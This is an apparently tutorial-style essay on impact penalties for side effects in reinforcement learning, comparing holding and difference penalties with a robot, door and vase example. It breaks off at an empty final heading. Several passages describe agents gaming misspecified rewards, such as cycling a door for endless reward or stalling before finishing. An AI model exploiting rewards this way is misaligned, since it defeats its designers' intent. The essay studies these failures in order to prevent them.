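# Impact penalties based on change in distance, and why undone side effects cost nothing

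## Side effects and the penalties used against them

Reinforcement learning methods train a program by trial and reward. The program acts, a formula written by its designer turns the result into a number called the reward, and training shifts the program towards behaviour that earns more reward. The formula usually describes a single task, so the program can break things along the way without reducing its reward. A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not call for and the formula does not cover. One remedy is an impact penalty, which the designer subtracts from the reward when the program changes its surroundings.

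Some impact penalties penalize a program at each step for the change in distance between the world and a reference state. Over a whole run, these penalties cancel except for the distance left at the end, so the program receives no net penalty for a side effect that it undoes.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The learner is called the agent, and whatever it acts on is called the environment. A state is a description of the environment at one moment, such as where a robot stands and which doors are open. In the simplest setting, the agent sees the whole state. An action is what the agent does in one step, and it leads to a new state, sometimes partly by chance. Work on side effects usually adds a no-op, an action that does nothing. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018), Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues give the no-op the same effect as turning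 the agent off for one step.

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For each state, it gives either an action or a probability for each possible action. Training is a search for a good policy.

A reward is the number the agent receives after a step, and the reward function is the designer's formula for it. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, states the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the largest expected return. This matters for penalties because the agent may regain at a later step what it lost at an earlier one, and only the total affects which policy is best.

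An episode is one run from a starting state to an end, which may come when the agent finishes the task or when time runs out. In the small grid worlds of *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019), for instance, an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal cell or after 20 steps.

The discount factor, written γ (gamma), is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ, so the discounted return is

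$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 10 at step 19 adds about 8.26 to the return. γ can also be read as the probability that the episode continues after each step, an interpretation that *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) takes from a standard textbook. At 0.99, the episode has a 1% chance of ending after each step.

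### The side-effects problem

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists side effects as one of five practical research problems about accidents in machine learning. In its example, a robot has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer could penalise breaking vases, but the room also has electrical sockets and walls, and it may not be feasible to list every kind of damage. A reward function that covers only one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that maximises it may cause a major disruption for a tiny gain on the task.

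The side-effects problem is how to specify everything that an agent ought to leave unchanged. It has the same structure as the frame problem in classical AI, which is how to specify everything that an action leaves unchanged.

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses the term "side effects" only for those that would still occur if the agent followed the best policy for its reward function, so better training does not remove them. The definition covers a robot that knocks over a vase because it has correctly worked out that its reward function gives the vase no value, but not one that bumps into the vase by mistake.

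Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, found both faults in the same agents. SafeLife is a grid world that runs on the rules of Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells live, die and spread. The agent earns points for building patterns on blue cells or for removing red ones. The reward function ignores the fragile green patterns that are also on the board, often next to the goals. Wainwright and Eckersley trained agents on the points alone and measured how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent. Early in training this damage fell by 30 to 50 per cent, as the agents stopped wandering and went for their goals. After that the damage stopped falling, though the agents kept getting better at the task. Some of the remaining damage came from mistakes, but more of it came from the reward, which gave agents no reason to avoid a green pattern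 when the quickest way to the exit ran through it.

The usual argument for penalizing change in general, even though some changes are harmless or welcome, is that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be negative on average because they disturb a status quo that may reflect human preferences. Lindner and colleagues likewise treat a penalty on large changes as a coarse approximation to the part of the reward function that the designer could not write down. The approximation is clearly wrong in some cases. For example, a robot that wipes up a spill on its way to the box improves the environment, but the penalty would still count against it. Designers who use such a penalty are assuming that beneficial changes are rarer, or matter less, than harmful ones, such as breaking a vase.

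### Baseline, distance and strength

A designer could also try to rule out side effects with a hard constraint, such as a rule that the agent must never make its starting state unreachable. Krakovna and colleagues object that this rule would forbid an agent to break eggs for an omelette, however high the reward for the omelette. A penalty, by contrast, can be large enough to outweigh the small gain from walking through a vase instead of round it, but too small to outweigh the large gain from breaking eggs.

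Another option is to penalize the agent's capacity to change things, whether or not it uses that capacity. Amodei and colleagues considered empowerment, a measure from information theory of how much an agent's actions can determine its future states. They found that it tracks precision of control better than size of effect. A button that cuts the power to a million houses, for example, counts for only one bit. Penalizing actual change avoids this problem but requires defining what counts as change.

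Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, wrote the agent's objective as U = u − μR, where u stands for success at the task, R for the impact and μ for a scaling factor. They also wanted u to have an upper bound, with a score near that bound fairly easy to reach, so that no enormous success at the task could pay for an enormous impact. Later work moved the subtraction into the reward at each step. In the notation of Lindner and colleagues, with small changes, the reward becomes

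$$r_{\text{task}} - \lambda \cdot D(s)$$

and the penalty has three parts that the designer can choose separately.

The penalty compares the present state with a baseline state. The baseline may be the initial state, the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, or the state that would exist if the agent had skipped only its last action. Each choice creates its own bad incentives in some environments. Armstrong and Levinstein used a variant of the second, a world in which nobody ever managed to turn the AI on.

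The distance D measures how far the present state is from the baseline, and it is zero at the baseline. A designer might compute it by counting altered objects, weighted by importance, or by measuring how much harder it has become to reach other states.

The penalty strength, λ (lambda), sets how much is subtracted from the task reward for each unit of distance. Other papers write β or μ for it. Naiff and Goel (2023) point out in *Low-impact agency* that the agent does nothing if the strength is too high and causes the damage anyway if it is too low.

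Naiff and Goel add that the agent needs a model of the world if the baseline is a state that never occurred or the penalty covers future effects. The agent has to predict these, so the penalty is only as good as the model, a requirement that the formula doesn't show.

### Three ways to charge

After choosing a baseline, a distance and a strength, a designer must still decide when to penalize the agent. The penalty can be added to the reward in quite different ways, and the choice determines how the agent is penalized for a side effect it later undoes.

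A **holding penalty** charges at every step for the distance at that step. If the action at step t leads to the state $s_{t+1}$, the agent receives

$$r_t - \lambda \, D(s_{t+1})$$

Krakovna and colleagues introduced their penalty in this form in 2018. The penalty applies at every step, so a door left open for ten steps adds ten times as much as a door left open for one. The agent therefore has a reason to put things back quickly. It may also have a reason to end the episode quickly, since the penalty stops there. *IncentRL* (2026), which concerns distance to a goal and not side effects, notes that a constant penalty applied until the episode ends can favour ending it sooner. An agent that has broken something beyond repair faces a constant penalty of this kind.

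A **difference penalty** charges only for the change in distance from one step to the next:

$$r_t - \lambda \, [\gamma D(s_{t+1}) - D(s_t)]$$

The new distance is multiplied by γ because the return is discounted; without discounting, the bracket is the new distance minus the old. The agent is penalized when it moves away from the baseline. While it stays at the same distance, the penalty is zero, or almost zero with discounting, and when it moves back, the bracket turns negative and the agent receives a reward. Griffin, Skalse and colleagues (2022) call their version a distance-impact penalty in *All's Well That Ends Well* and prove that its size depends only on the agent's final impact on the environment. Wainwright and Eckersley had already used a similar, simple penalty in SafeLife, deducting λ when a cell left its starting value and restoring λ if the agent reset the cell.

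The third way compares each action with doing nothing. Write $d(x, y)$ for the distance between two states. The agent then receives

$$r_t - \lambda \, d(\text{state after the action},\ \text{state after a no-op})$$

Turner and colleagues use this kind of penalty in a method called attainable utility preservation. They give the agent a set of extra reward functions, 30 random ones by default in their experiments. For each function, they estimate how much reward the agent could still obtain after the action and after a no-op, and they add up the absolute differences. They divide this sum by the total reward the agent could obtain after the no-op, so that the scale of the extra rewards does not matter. Turner's later thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), shows that a penalty of this kind approximates a true distance between the two resulting states. The method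 gives no penalty for doing nothing and penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it.

### A robot, a door and a vase

A small example makes the three forms easy to compare. A robot has to fetch a parcel. It receives a reward of 10 when it delivers the parcel on the last step, and loses 0.1 on every step. The discount factor γ is 0.99 and the penalty strength λ is 1. The baseline is the initial state, with the door shut and the vase whole. An open door counts as distance 1 and a broken vase as distance 5. Nothing in the house moves unless the robot moves it, so measuring distance from the initial state gives the same result as measuring it from the state the house would be in had the robot never acted.

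Steps are numbered from 0. On route A, the robot opens the door at step 0, closes it at step 10, and ends the episode after 20 steps. Route B is the same except that the robot stands idle at step 10 and leaves the door open. Route C is a shortcut that avoids the door. On it, the robot breaks the vase at step 4 and ends the episode after 15 steps.

| Route | Side effect | Steps | Distance at the end | Task return, no discounting | Task return, γ = 0.99 |
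|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | door opened, then closed | 20 | 0 | 8.0 | 6.44 |
| B | door left open | 20 | 1 | 8.0 | 6.44 |
| C | vase broken | 15 | 5 | 8.5 | 7.29 |

For now, the distance excludes the parcel's position. Moving the parcel changes the house too, but the task requires that change, so including it would penalize the robot for doing its job.

With no penalty, the robot takes route C because it values saving five steps more than the vase. It has no preference between A and B. If it could keep walking at step 10 instead of standing idle, it would finish one step earlier than on route A, which would give it a reason to leave the door open.

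Without discounting, the holding penalty subtracts 10 from the robot's return on route A, because the door is open in ten of the states it passes through. It subtracts 20 on route B and 55 on route C. This puts the routes in the desired order, but the aim is to penalize only B and C, and route A's return falls from 8 to −2 even though the house ends up exactly as it began. Whether that is a fault depends on whether an open door does any harm in the meantime.

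If each action is compared with a no-op, opening the door adds a penalty of 1, because a no-op would have left it shut. Closing it adds another 1, because by then a no-op would have left it open. The totals are 2 for route A, 1 for route B and 5 for route C, so the robot is penalized more for tidying up than for leaving the door open. The penalty for closing arises because the distance is the same in both directions, and a distance that counts only losses could remove it. Even then, A and B would have the same penalty, and the robot would still have no reason to shut the door. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues describe a similar case, in which wind from an open door knocks over a vase and a penalty of this type gives the agent no incentive to prevent it.

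Under the difference penalty, opening the door adds 1 to the robot's total penalty and closing it subtracts 1. The total is 0 for route A, 1 for route B and 5 for route C.

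## Writing the penalty as a change in distance

The totals of 0, 1 and 5 for the three routes come from a cancellation that occurs for any route and any distance. It is easiest to see without discounting.

### How the terms cancel

An episode of T steps passes through the states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$. The changes in distance add up to

$$[D(s_1) - D(s_0)] + [D(s_2) - D(s_1)] + \dots + [D(s_T) - D(s_{T-1})] = D(s_T) - D(s_0)$$

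Every distance between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign, as the new distance of one step, and once with a minus sign, as the old distance of the next. These terms cancel, leaving only the first and last distances. If the baseline is the initial state, $D(s_0)$ is zero and the penalty for the whole episode is $\lambda D(s_T)$.

On route A, the charge for opening the door works like a deposit, which the robot gets back when it closes the door.

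| Route | Payments under the difference penalty | Total | Return after the penalty | Holding penalty | Return after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | pays 1 at step 0, receives 1 at step 10 | 0 | 8.0 | 10 | −2.0 |
| B | pays 1 at step 0 | 1 | 7.0 | 20 | −12.0 |
| C | pays 5 at step 4 | 5 | 3.5 | 55 | −46.5 |

The task reward is 8.0 on both A and B, so the refund is the robot's reason to shut the door. Naiff and Goel defend this incentive with the example of a robot that has to open a door to get groceries and should close it before leaving. They are more wary of an agent that reverses changes from long ago, because people may since have made decisions that depend on those changes.

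Without discounting, the robot gets the same 1 back whether it closes the door at step 1 or at step 19, so it has no reason to hurry. It would also get the 1 back if the wind blew the door shut, because the formula depends only on the distances, not on what changed them.

A designer could get the same total penalty by applying $\lambda D(s_T)$ once, at the end. Applying it step by step assigns each part of the penalty to the action that changed the distance, which gives the learning algorithm more feedback than a single penalty after 20 steps.

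### What a long disturbance costs

On a graph of distance against time, the holding penalty is the area under the curve, and the difference penalty is the curve's final height. The two penalties can therefore rank the same pair of routes in opposite orders.

Suppose the door is near the end of the route, and the robot opens it at step 17 and leaves it open. The door is open in the last three states, so the holding penalty is 3. On route A, where the robot shuts the door again, the holding penalty is 10. The holding penalty is therefore larger for the long temporary change than for the short permanent one, although both changes have size 1. The difference penalty is 1 for the permanent change and 0 for the temporary one.

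The holding penalty can even lead the robot to break the vase. If the vase stands near the end of the shortcut and the robot breaks it at step 13, the distance is 5 in only two states, so the holding penalty is 10, the same as for route A. The shortcut then leaves the robot with −1.5 and route A leaves it with −2, so the robot takes the shortcut and breaks the vase. Under the difference penalty, the shortcut leaves it with 3.5 and route A leaves it with 8, so it takes route A and the vase stays intact.

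A smaller λ would not fix this. The two holding penalties are equal, so they cancel at any λ, and the shortcut still scores half a point higher. With λ at 1, the holding penalty also makes the errand itself pointless, because a robot that stood still for 20 steps would end on −2 too.

### The distance-impact penalty

Griffin and colleagues presented their version at a workshop on machine learning safety at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. In the form that Naiff and Goel give, the designer first picks features of the world that matter, and Φ(s) stands for the list of their values in state s. With d for a distance between two such lists, and a superscript b for the baseline, the impact of one step without discounting is

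$$d(\Phi(s_{t+1}), \Phi^b_{t+1}) - d(\Phi(s_t), \Phi^b_t)$$

The baseline has a time index because it can change even if the robot never acts, for instance when the owner of the house comes home. The terms still cancel, because the distance at the end of one step equals the distance at the start of the next. If the agent started at the baseline, the only term left is the distance between the final state and the baseline at that moment. The terms no longer cancel if the baseline restarts from the agent's latest state at every step, which is why a comparison with a no-op penalizes the robot for closing the door.

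Griffin and colleagues describe the penalty as immediately compatible with model-free algorithms, which learn from rewards without building a model of the environment. This is clearest when the baseline is the initial state, because the algorithm then needs only the distances before and after the step and doesn't have to predict what the world would be like without the agent.

A designer will rarely get the distance exactly right, and much of the paper's theory covers the consequences. Griffin and colleagues extend earlier results on reward shaping, the practice of adding rewards to guide learning. They prove necessary and sufficient conditions for a misspecified penalty to leave the optimal policies unchanged, and they give error bounds for optimal policies.

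Results of this kind are possible because the intermediate distances cancel, leaving only the first and last. Two distance measures therefore give every policy the same total penalty if they agree on the initial state and on every state where an episode can end. For example, a designer could greatly overestimate the distance for states where a door is partway through its swing, and the best route would stay the same as long as no episode ended in one of those states.

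An error bound follows in the same way. Suppose the designer's distance is wrong by at most ε on the final states and correct on the initial one. The total penalty for any policy is then wrong by at most λε. The policy that looks best under the wrong distance may look up to λε better than it is, and the truly best policy may look up to λε worse, so the chosen policy can fall short of the best one by at most 2λε. If the designer scores the broken vase at 4 instead of 5, route C gains one point, and the robot still prefers route A by 8 to 4.5.

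Griffin and colleagues also tested the penalties in a range of grid worlds, and report that the penalties prevented side effects while letting the agents complete their tasks. The designer of a grid world can usually list everything that might change, so the experiments are better evidence that the formula works than that anyone can define a good distance for a real house.

### Rules that pay for going in circles

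A designer who mainly wants the robot to tidy up might keep the reward of λ times any fall in distance but drop the penalty for a rise. Opening the door would then incur no impact penalty, and closing it would earn a reward of 1. The two steps reduce task reward by 0.2, so the robot gains 0.8 each time it opens and closes the door. Without discounting, it loses nothing by delivering the parcel late, so its best policy is to open and close the door for as long as the episode allows and then deliver the parcel. If the episode has no time limit, the return is unbounded.

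The opposite rule keeps the penalty for opening the door but drops the refund for closing it. The robot can't gain by repeatedly opening and closing the door, but routes A and B now both carry a penalty of 1, so it no longer has a reason to close the door. A partial refund falls in between. If opening carries a penalty of 1 and closing returns 0.7, each round adds a net penalty of 0.3, which may suit a designer who thinks that opening the door does a little harm by itself. With a refund of 1.3, the robot can again gain by repeating the round endlessly, earning 0.1 each time after the deduction for the two steps.

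Only one family of rules gives every closed cycle a total penalty of exactly zero. *ViStep-RL* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof for rewards based on progress on a task. The paper does not deal with side effects, but the argument carries over if distance replaces progress. Let F(x, y) be the penalty for a step that changes the distance from x to y, and suppose that the penalties add up to zero over every sequence of distances that ends where it began.

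The simplest such sequence stays at 0 for one step, so F(0, 0) = 0. Now write h(x) for F(0, x), the charge for going straight from the baseline to distance x. The sequence from 0 to x and back to 0 must also cost nothing, so

$$F(x, 0) = -h(x)$$

The last sequence goes from 0 to x, then to y, then back to 0. Its three charges give

$$h(x) + F(x, y) - h(y) = 0, \quad \text{so} \quad F(x, y) = h(y) - h(x)$$

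The penalty for any step is therefore the change in a single function h. Conversely, any penalty of this form sums to zero around a cycle, because the values of h cancel as the distances did. The holding penalty, F(x, y) = y, does not sum to zero around every cycle. A robot that stands still at distance 1 completes a cycle with each step and receives a penalty of 1 each time.

The function h need not be the distance itself. With h(x) = x², the penalty is 1 for an open door and 25 for a broken vase. A designer can thus penalize large disturbances disproportionately, while a change that the robot undoes still adds no penalty overall.

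### Changes with no way back

The proof assumes that the distance can move from any value to any other and back. To see what happens when it can't, we can represent each state as a point and each possible step as an arrow labelled with its penalty. *Broadcasting on Two-Dimensional Regular Grids* (2020) includes a theorem about such graphs. If there are finitely many points and the arrows lead from every point to every other, the penalties around every circuit sum to zero exactly when each point can be given a number so that every arrow's penalty is the difference between the numbers at its two ends.

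If two paths lead from the initial state to some state s and a third leads back, each outward path forms a circuit with the path back. Both circuits have a total penalty of zero, so the two outward paths must have the same total penalty. That total is the number to attach to s. A step from s to a neighbouring state adds its own penalty to the total, so that penalty must be the neighbour's number minus the number for s.

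This argument requires a path back to the earlier state, and a broken vase can't be restored. No circuit contains the step that breaks the vase, so the requirement that every circuit have zero total penalty doesn't constrain the penalty for that step. A rule could meet this requirement and still give a penalty of 5 when the robot knocks the vase over with its arm and 2 when it uses its wheels. The robot would then learn to use its wheels, even though both leave the same pieces on the floor.

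The difference penalty rules this out because it depends only on the resulting state. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) work with this stronger property in *Calculus on MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of an agent acting in an environment.) They compare such rewards to a conservative force in physics, where the energy needed to get from one place to another depends on the two places and not on the path. Without discounting, the change in a potential along an arrow is its gradient on a graph.

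Jenner and colleagues also prove a converse for discounted episodes that never end. If a bounded reward has the same discounted total along every infinite path from a given starting state, it must equal the discount factor times some bounded potential at the next state, minus that potential at the current state. Reinforcement learning researchers call such rewards potential shaping, and adding one may leave the optimal policies unchanged, depending on how episodes end.

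Someone who writes the penalties by hand, one for each kind of action, can't always verify the property by checking only short loops. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) applies the same mathematics to ranking items from pairwise comparisons. If the data include a comparison for every pair, consistency on every triangle guarantees a single score for each item. This guarantee no longer holds when some comparisons are missing, and the paper gives an example in which every triangle is consistent but a loop of six items is not. Most environments resemble the case with missing comparisons, since few pairs of states are one step apart.

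Jenner and colleagues give a condition under which a short check is enough in their discounted setting. The check compares pairs of two-step paths that have the same start and the same end. It is enough for all such pairs to agree if any two steps out of a state can be followed by steps that meet again. Breaking a vase violates this condition too, because a robot that has broken the vase can never rejoin the path on which the vase is whole. It is safer to compute one number for each state and subtract, because the property then holds without any check.

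### Evidence from rewards for progress

Chen and colleagues tested the choice between penalizing a level and penalizing a change, but with a reward in place of the penalty. Their agents are models that work through a series of images with tools such as text recognition, and must save what they find because earlier images disappear from view. A checking program splits each task into subgoals and tracks which ones the agent has backed with valid evidence. The potential is roughly the share of subgoals that currently pass, with partial credit for retrieving saved records. At each step, the agent receives the change in the potential minus a penalty for errors. An agent that loses a piece of evidence and later recovers it gains nothing over the cycle, and is still penalized for any errors along the way.

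The alternative reward at each step is the potential itself, which makes it the counterpart of the holding penalty. Chen and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL under each reward, with the same starting point and training budget. They counted an episode as a strict success only if every subgoal passed, including the final answer.

| Reward for progress | Strict success, 500 episodes | Strict success, 200 held-out episodes |
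|---|---|---|
| Change in the potential | 25.8% | 15.5% |
| None | 23.8% | 12.5% |
| The potential itself, at every step | 22.6% | 12.0% |

The gap between the first and last rows is 3.2 points, with a 95% interval of 1.0 to 5.6 points on the 500 episodes. Rewarding the level of potential did slightly worse than giving no reward for progress. Chen and colleagues also show how such a reward can mislead an agent. In a long enough episode, an agent that quickly completes every subgoal except the answer and then waits can collect more reward than one that advances steadily and finishes. Rewarding the change in potential ranks the two correctly regardless of episode length.

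The advantage is modest, and it doesn't appear on every measure. On the 500 episodes, the model with no progress reward had the highest average share of subgoals passed, at 54.1% compared with 51.8% for the model rewarded for changes. The incentive is also different for side effects, because a penalty on a bad level encourages an agent to hurry or stop early, while a reward for a good level encourages it to linger. The experiment supports the view that rewarding an agent repeatedly for an unchanged state can distort its behaviour, but the percentages are weak evidence of how a household robot would behave.

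Another of their comparisons is relevant to whether a penalty should apply at each step or once at the end. With the larger, 7-billion-parameter model and the same update method, a reward for the final answer alone led to 53.5% strict success on a separate set of 200 episodes, while the step-by-step reward led to 60.0%. The two rewards also measure different things, so timing may account for only part of the gain.

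The cancellation also limits the effect of the agent's errors in measuring the distance. Chen and colleagues show that if every reading is off by at most ε, the sum of the changes is off by at most 2ε, or by at most ε if the first reading is exact. The sum of the readings can be off by ε for every step. If a robot's camera adds 0.1 to every distance after the first on a 20-step route, the holding penalty is off by 2 and the difference penalty by 0.1.

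The penalties at individual steps can still be wrong. If the reading flickers from 0 to 0.1 and back while the robot is nowhere near the door, the robot receives a penalty of 0.1 at one step and a credit of 0.1 at the next. These errors cancel in the total, but a training method that evaluates each action by its own reward, like the one in *ViStep-RL*, will give some weight to both.

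## Matching the penalty to the discount factor

When later rewards count for less, the penalty for opening the door and the reward for closing it no longer cancel by themselves. The robot receives the penalty at step 0, at full weight. If it receives an equal reward for closing the door at step 10, that reward has a weight of γ¹⁰, which is 0.904 when γ is 0.99.

An undiscounted return doesn't have this problem, so *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) leaves γ out when it adds potential-based rewards for an agent that maximises its average reward per step.

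### The discounted sum

The discount-matched difference multiplies the new distance by γ. With its discount weight, the charge at step t is

$$\gamma^t[\gamma D(s_{t+1}) - D(s_t)] = \gamma^{t+1}D(s_{t+1}) - \gamma^t D(s_t)$$

The next step contains the term $-\gamma^{t+1}D(s_{t+1})$, which cancels the first term on the right. The extra γ gives each distance the same weight when it enters the sum as the new distance and when it leaves as the old one. Over T steps, only the two ends remain:

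$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t[\gamma D(s_{t+1}) - D(s_t)] = \gamma^T D(s_T) - D(s_0)$$

An agent that starts at the baseline therefore loses $\lambda\gamma^T D(s_T)$ over the episode, which shrinks as the episode gets longer. Naiff and Goel give this total for the penalty that Griffin and colleagues proposed. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) gives the same two end terms for potentials in general.

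On route A, with λ at 1, the payments look like this:

| Step | What happens | Reward from the penalty term | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | the robot opens the door | −0.99 | −0.990 |
| 1 to 9 | the door stays open | +0.01 at each step | +0.086 in all |
| 10 | the robot closes the door | +1 | +0.904 |
| 11 to 19 | the door stays shut | 0 | 0 |

The total is exactly zero, without rounding. The nine small rewards add up to 0.01 × (γ + γ² + … + γ⁹), which equals γ − γ¹⁰. Adding γ¹⁰, the discounted reward for undoing the side effect, gives γ, which equals the penalty at step 0. The small rewards exactly offset the discounting of the final reward, so the robot neither gains nor loses by leaving the side effect in place for ten steps.

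The reward of 0.01 for an open door comes from multiplying an unchanged distance by γ, not from a mistake in the code. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, note that a constant potential is equivalent to adding a constant to every reward, and a potential of −1 with γ at 0.99 gives a constant of 0.01. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common claim that a cycle generates no shaping reward. The discounted sum of the shaping rewards around a cycle has to reduce to the terms for the first and last states, but the rewards for individual steps may well be nonzero.

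Anyone who monitors training by adding up undiscounted rewards will see a different total. On route A, that total is −0.99 + 0.09 + 1 = 0.10, so the agent appears to gain from opening and closing a door.

The small rewards can also mislead an agent early in training. After the robot has broken the vase, at distance 5, it receives 0.05 for each step on which nothing changes. If it then scratches a table and adds 0.04 to the distance, the penalty term is still about +0.01. Müller and Kudenko show that when the potential is negative, a small enough worsening earns a positive reward. They also show why this matters to Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action and updates the estimate after each try. If all estimates start at zero and the task reward for the step is zero, scratching the table raises the estimate for that action, and the agent may repeat it before discovering that standing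 still earns 0.05. The best policy is unaffected, but the agent may take longer to find it.

### What the plain difference costs

The plain difference leaves out the γ. Suppose the agent makes a change of size m at step i and undoes it k steps later. It pays m with weight $\gamma^i$ and gets m back with weight $\gamma^{i+k}$, so with λ at 1 the cycle costs

$$m\gamma^i(1-\gamma^k)$$

For a door opened at step 0, this is 0.096 if the robot closes it after 10 steps, about 0.5 after 69, and 0.634 after 100. If the robot never closes the door, this is 1, the full penalty for opening it.

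The cost depends heavily on the discount factor:

| Discount factor | Door closed after 10 steps | Door closed after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | 0.263 | 0.952 |
| 0.99 | 0.096 | 0.634 |
| 0.999 | 0.010 | 0.095 |

Wainwright and Eckersley used the first of these values in SafeLife, with a penalty that does not include γ. After discounting, an agent that disturbs a cell there and restores it 100 steps later still incurs about 95% of the penalty for never restoring it, even though the initial penalty and the later refund are both exactly λ.

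Wainwright and Eckersley chose 0.97 for a different reason: it eased two problems with learning from SafeLife's task reward. That reward is also a plain difference, between the board's score after the step and its score before. The agent gains three points when it adds a live cell to a blue goal and loses them if the cell later dies. With γ close to 1, the gains and losses tended to balance out, which made exploration difficult. With a much lower γ, agents guarded so hard against immediate losses that they often got stuck in positions where they were holding a pattern together. Choosing 0.97 also set the penalty for a temporary side effect, so they didn't have to choose that separately.

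In a reward, leaving out γ has the opposite effect. An agent that gains three points and loses them ten steps later ends up with a net discounted reward of 0.79. A plain difference therefore rewards temporary successes and penalizes temporary side effects.

### A rent on displacement

The plain difference is closely related to the holding penalty. We can split the new distance into a share γ and a share 1 − γ:

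$$D(s_{t+1}) - D(s_t) = [\gamma D(s_{t+1}) - D(s_t)] + (1-\gamma)D(s_{t+1})$$

The bracket is the discount-matched difference, and the last term is a holding penalty scaled by 1 − γ. Discounting and adding up over an episode that starts at the baseline gives

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t[D(s_{t+1}) - D(s_t)] = \gamma^T D(s_T) + (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t D(s_{t+1})$$

In an endless task, T grows without limit. If the distance has an upper bound, $\gamma^T D(s_T)$ shrinks to zero, and what remains is

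$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t[D(s_{t+1}) - D(s_t)] = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D(s_{t+1})$$

This holds for every run, so it also holds on average when outcomes are random. In an endless task with γ at 0.99, a plain difference penalty of strength 1 and a holding penalty of strength 0.01 add up to the same total for any given policy, so the same policies score best under both. The designer may have meant to penalise only changes in distance, but the agent in effect receives a penalty of 1% of the distance at every step.

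In a finite episode, the agent pays both the rent and the final charge. The three routes show how the two add up, with λ at 1 and γ at 0.99:

| Route | Discount-matched difference | Plain difference | Discounted holding penalty | Return after the matched penalty | Return after the plain penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: door opened, then closed | 0 | 0.096 | 9.56 | 6.44 | 6.35 |
| B: door left open | 0.818 | 1 | 18.21 | 5.62 | 5.44 |
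| C: vase broken | 4.300 | 4.803 | 50.27 | 2.99 | 2.49 |

In each row, the plain penalty equals the matched penalty plus a hundredth of the holding penalty. For route B, the sum is 0.818 + 0.182. Both difference penalties put the routes in the desired order, and the choice between them hardly matters over 20 steps. The holding penalty gives even route A a negative return, −3.12.

If the robot breaks the vase at step 13 instead of step 4, the plain difference penalty falls from 4.80 to 4.39, because the robot is penalized for fewer steps with the vase broken before the episode ends. The matched penalty stays at 4.30. The plain penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to undo changes early and delay permanent damage. Under the matched penalty, the timing of these actions doesn't affect the total, provided the episode's length stays the same.

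### Other ways to get the factor wrong

The same algebra covers any factor that a designer might put in front of the new distance. If the penalty uses g where the return uses γ, the total over an episode is

$$\lambda\left[\gamma^T D(s_T) + (g-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t D(s_{t+1})\right]$$

When g is 1, the penalty is the plain change in distance from the baseline. When g equals γ, the ongoing penalty for staying away from the baseline disappears. When g is below γ, the agent is rewarded for staying away.

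That could happen if someone wrote 0.99 into the penalty and later trained the agent on an undiscounted return. A robot at distance 20 would then receive 0.2 per step and lose only 0.1 to the step cost. With no time limit, it could recover the initial penalty and keep accumulating reward forever without delivering the parcel. An agent that starts at the baseline can't exploit the plain difference this way, since both terms in its total are zero or positive. If a designer is unsure which discount factor the training code will use, leaving out γ is the safer error.

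Reward code can omit the discount factor and so unintentionally add a penalty for each step a side effect remains. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards written by language models and notes that they don't enforce the discount correction, so it doesn't claim that they are guaranteed to preserve the best policy.

The penalty has to match the γ in the return. Some distances have their own discount factor, applied to the time it takes to reach other states, and its value can be different.

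The strength λ can cause a similar mismatch if it changes during an episode. Suppose λ is 0.5 when the robot opens the door and 1 when it closes it. If each step simply uses the current strength, the robot pays about 0.5 and gets back 1. Bahrpeyma sets out the remedy for changing potentials in general, which is to use the value in force on arrival for the new state and the value in force on departure for the old one. The step's charge becomes

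$$\gamma\lambda_{t+1}D(s_{t+1}) - \lambda_t D(s_t)$$

and the robot has to top up its deposit when the strength rises. The same care applies to training methods that store past steps and reuse them. Bahrpeyma points out that updating only the arrival value of a stored step breaks the cancellation. Updating both values to one current potential avoids that error, though the agent is then learning from a reward that changes with each update.

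A constant factor also works only for exponential discounting. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) compares the usual exponential weights $\gamma^t$ with hyperbolic weights 1/(1 + kt), which fit human behaviour better. With k = 1, the hyperbolic weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. For the distance terms to cancel, the factor on the new distance would have to be 1/2 at the first step, 2/3 at the second and 3/4 at the third.

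Even a changing factor would not be enough if the agent restarted its discounting at every decision. Skalse and Abate cite a proof that only exponential discounting keeps an agent's preferences consistent over time. Suppose a robot with hyperbolic discounting must walk five steps back to a door and use a sixth to shut it. Each step subtracts 0.1, and shutting the door earns a refund of 1. The trip is worth about +0.01 when the robot evaluates it 20 steps in advance, but −0.08 when it is time to turn back. So the robot would open the door intending to close it, then leave it open.

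### When the rent is useful

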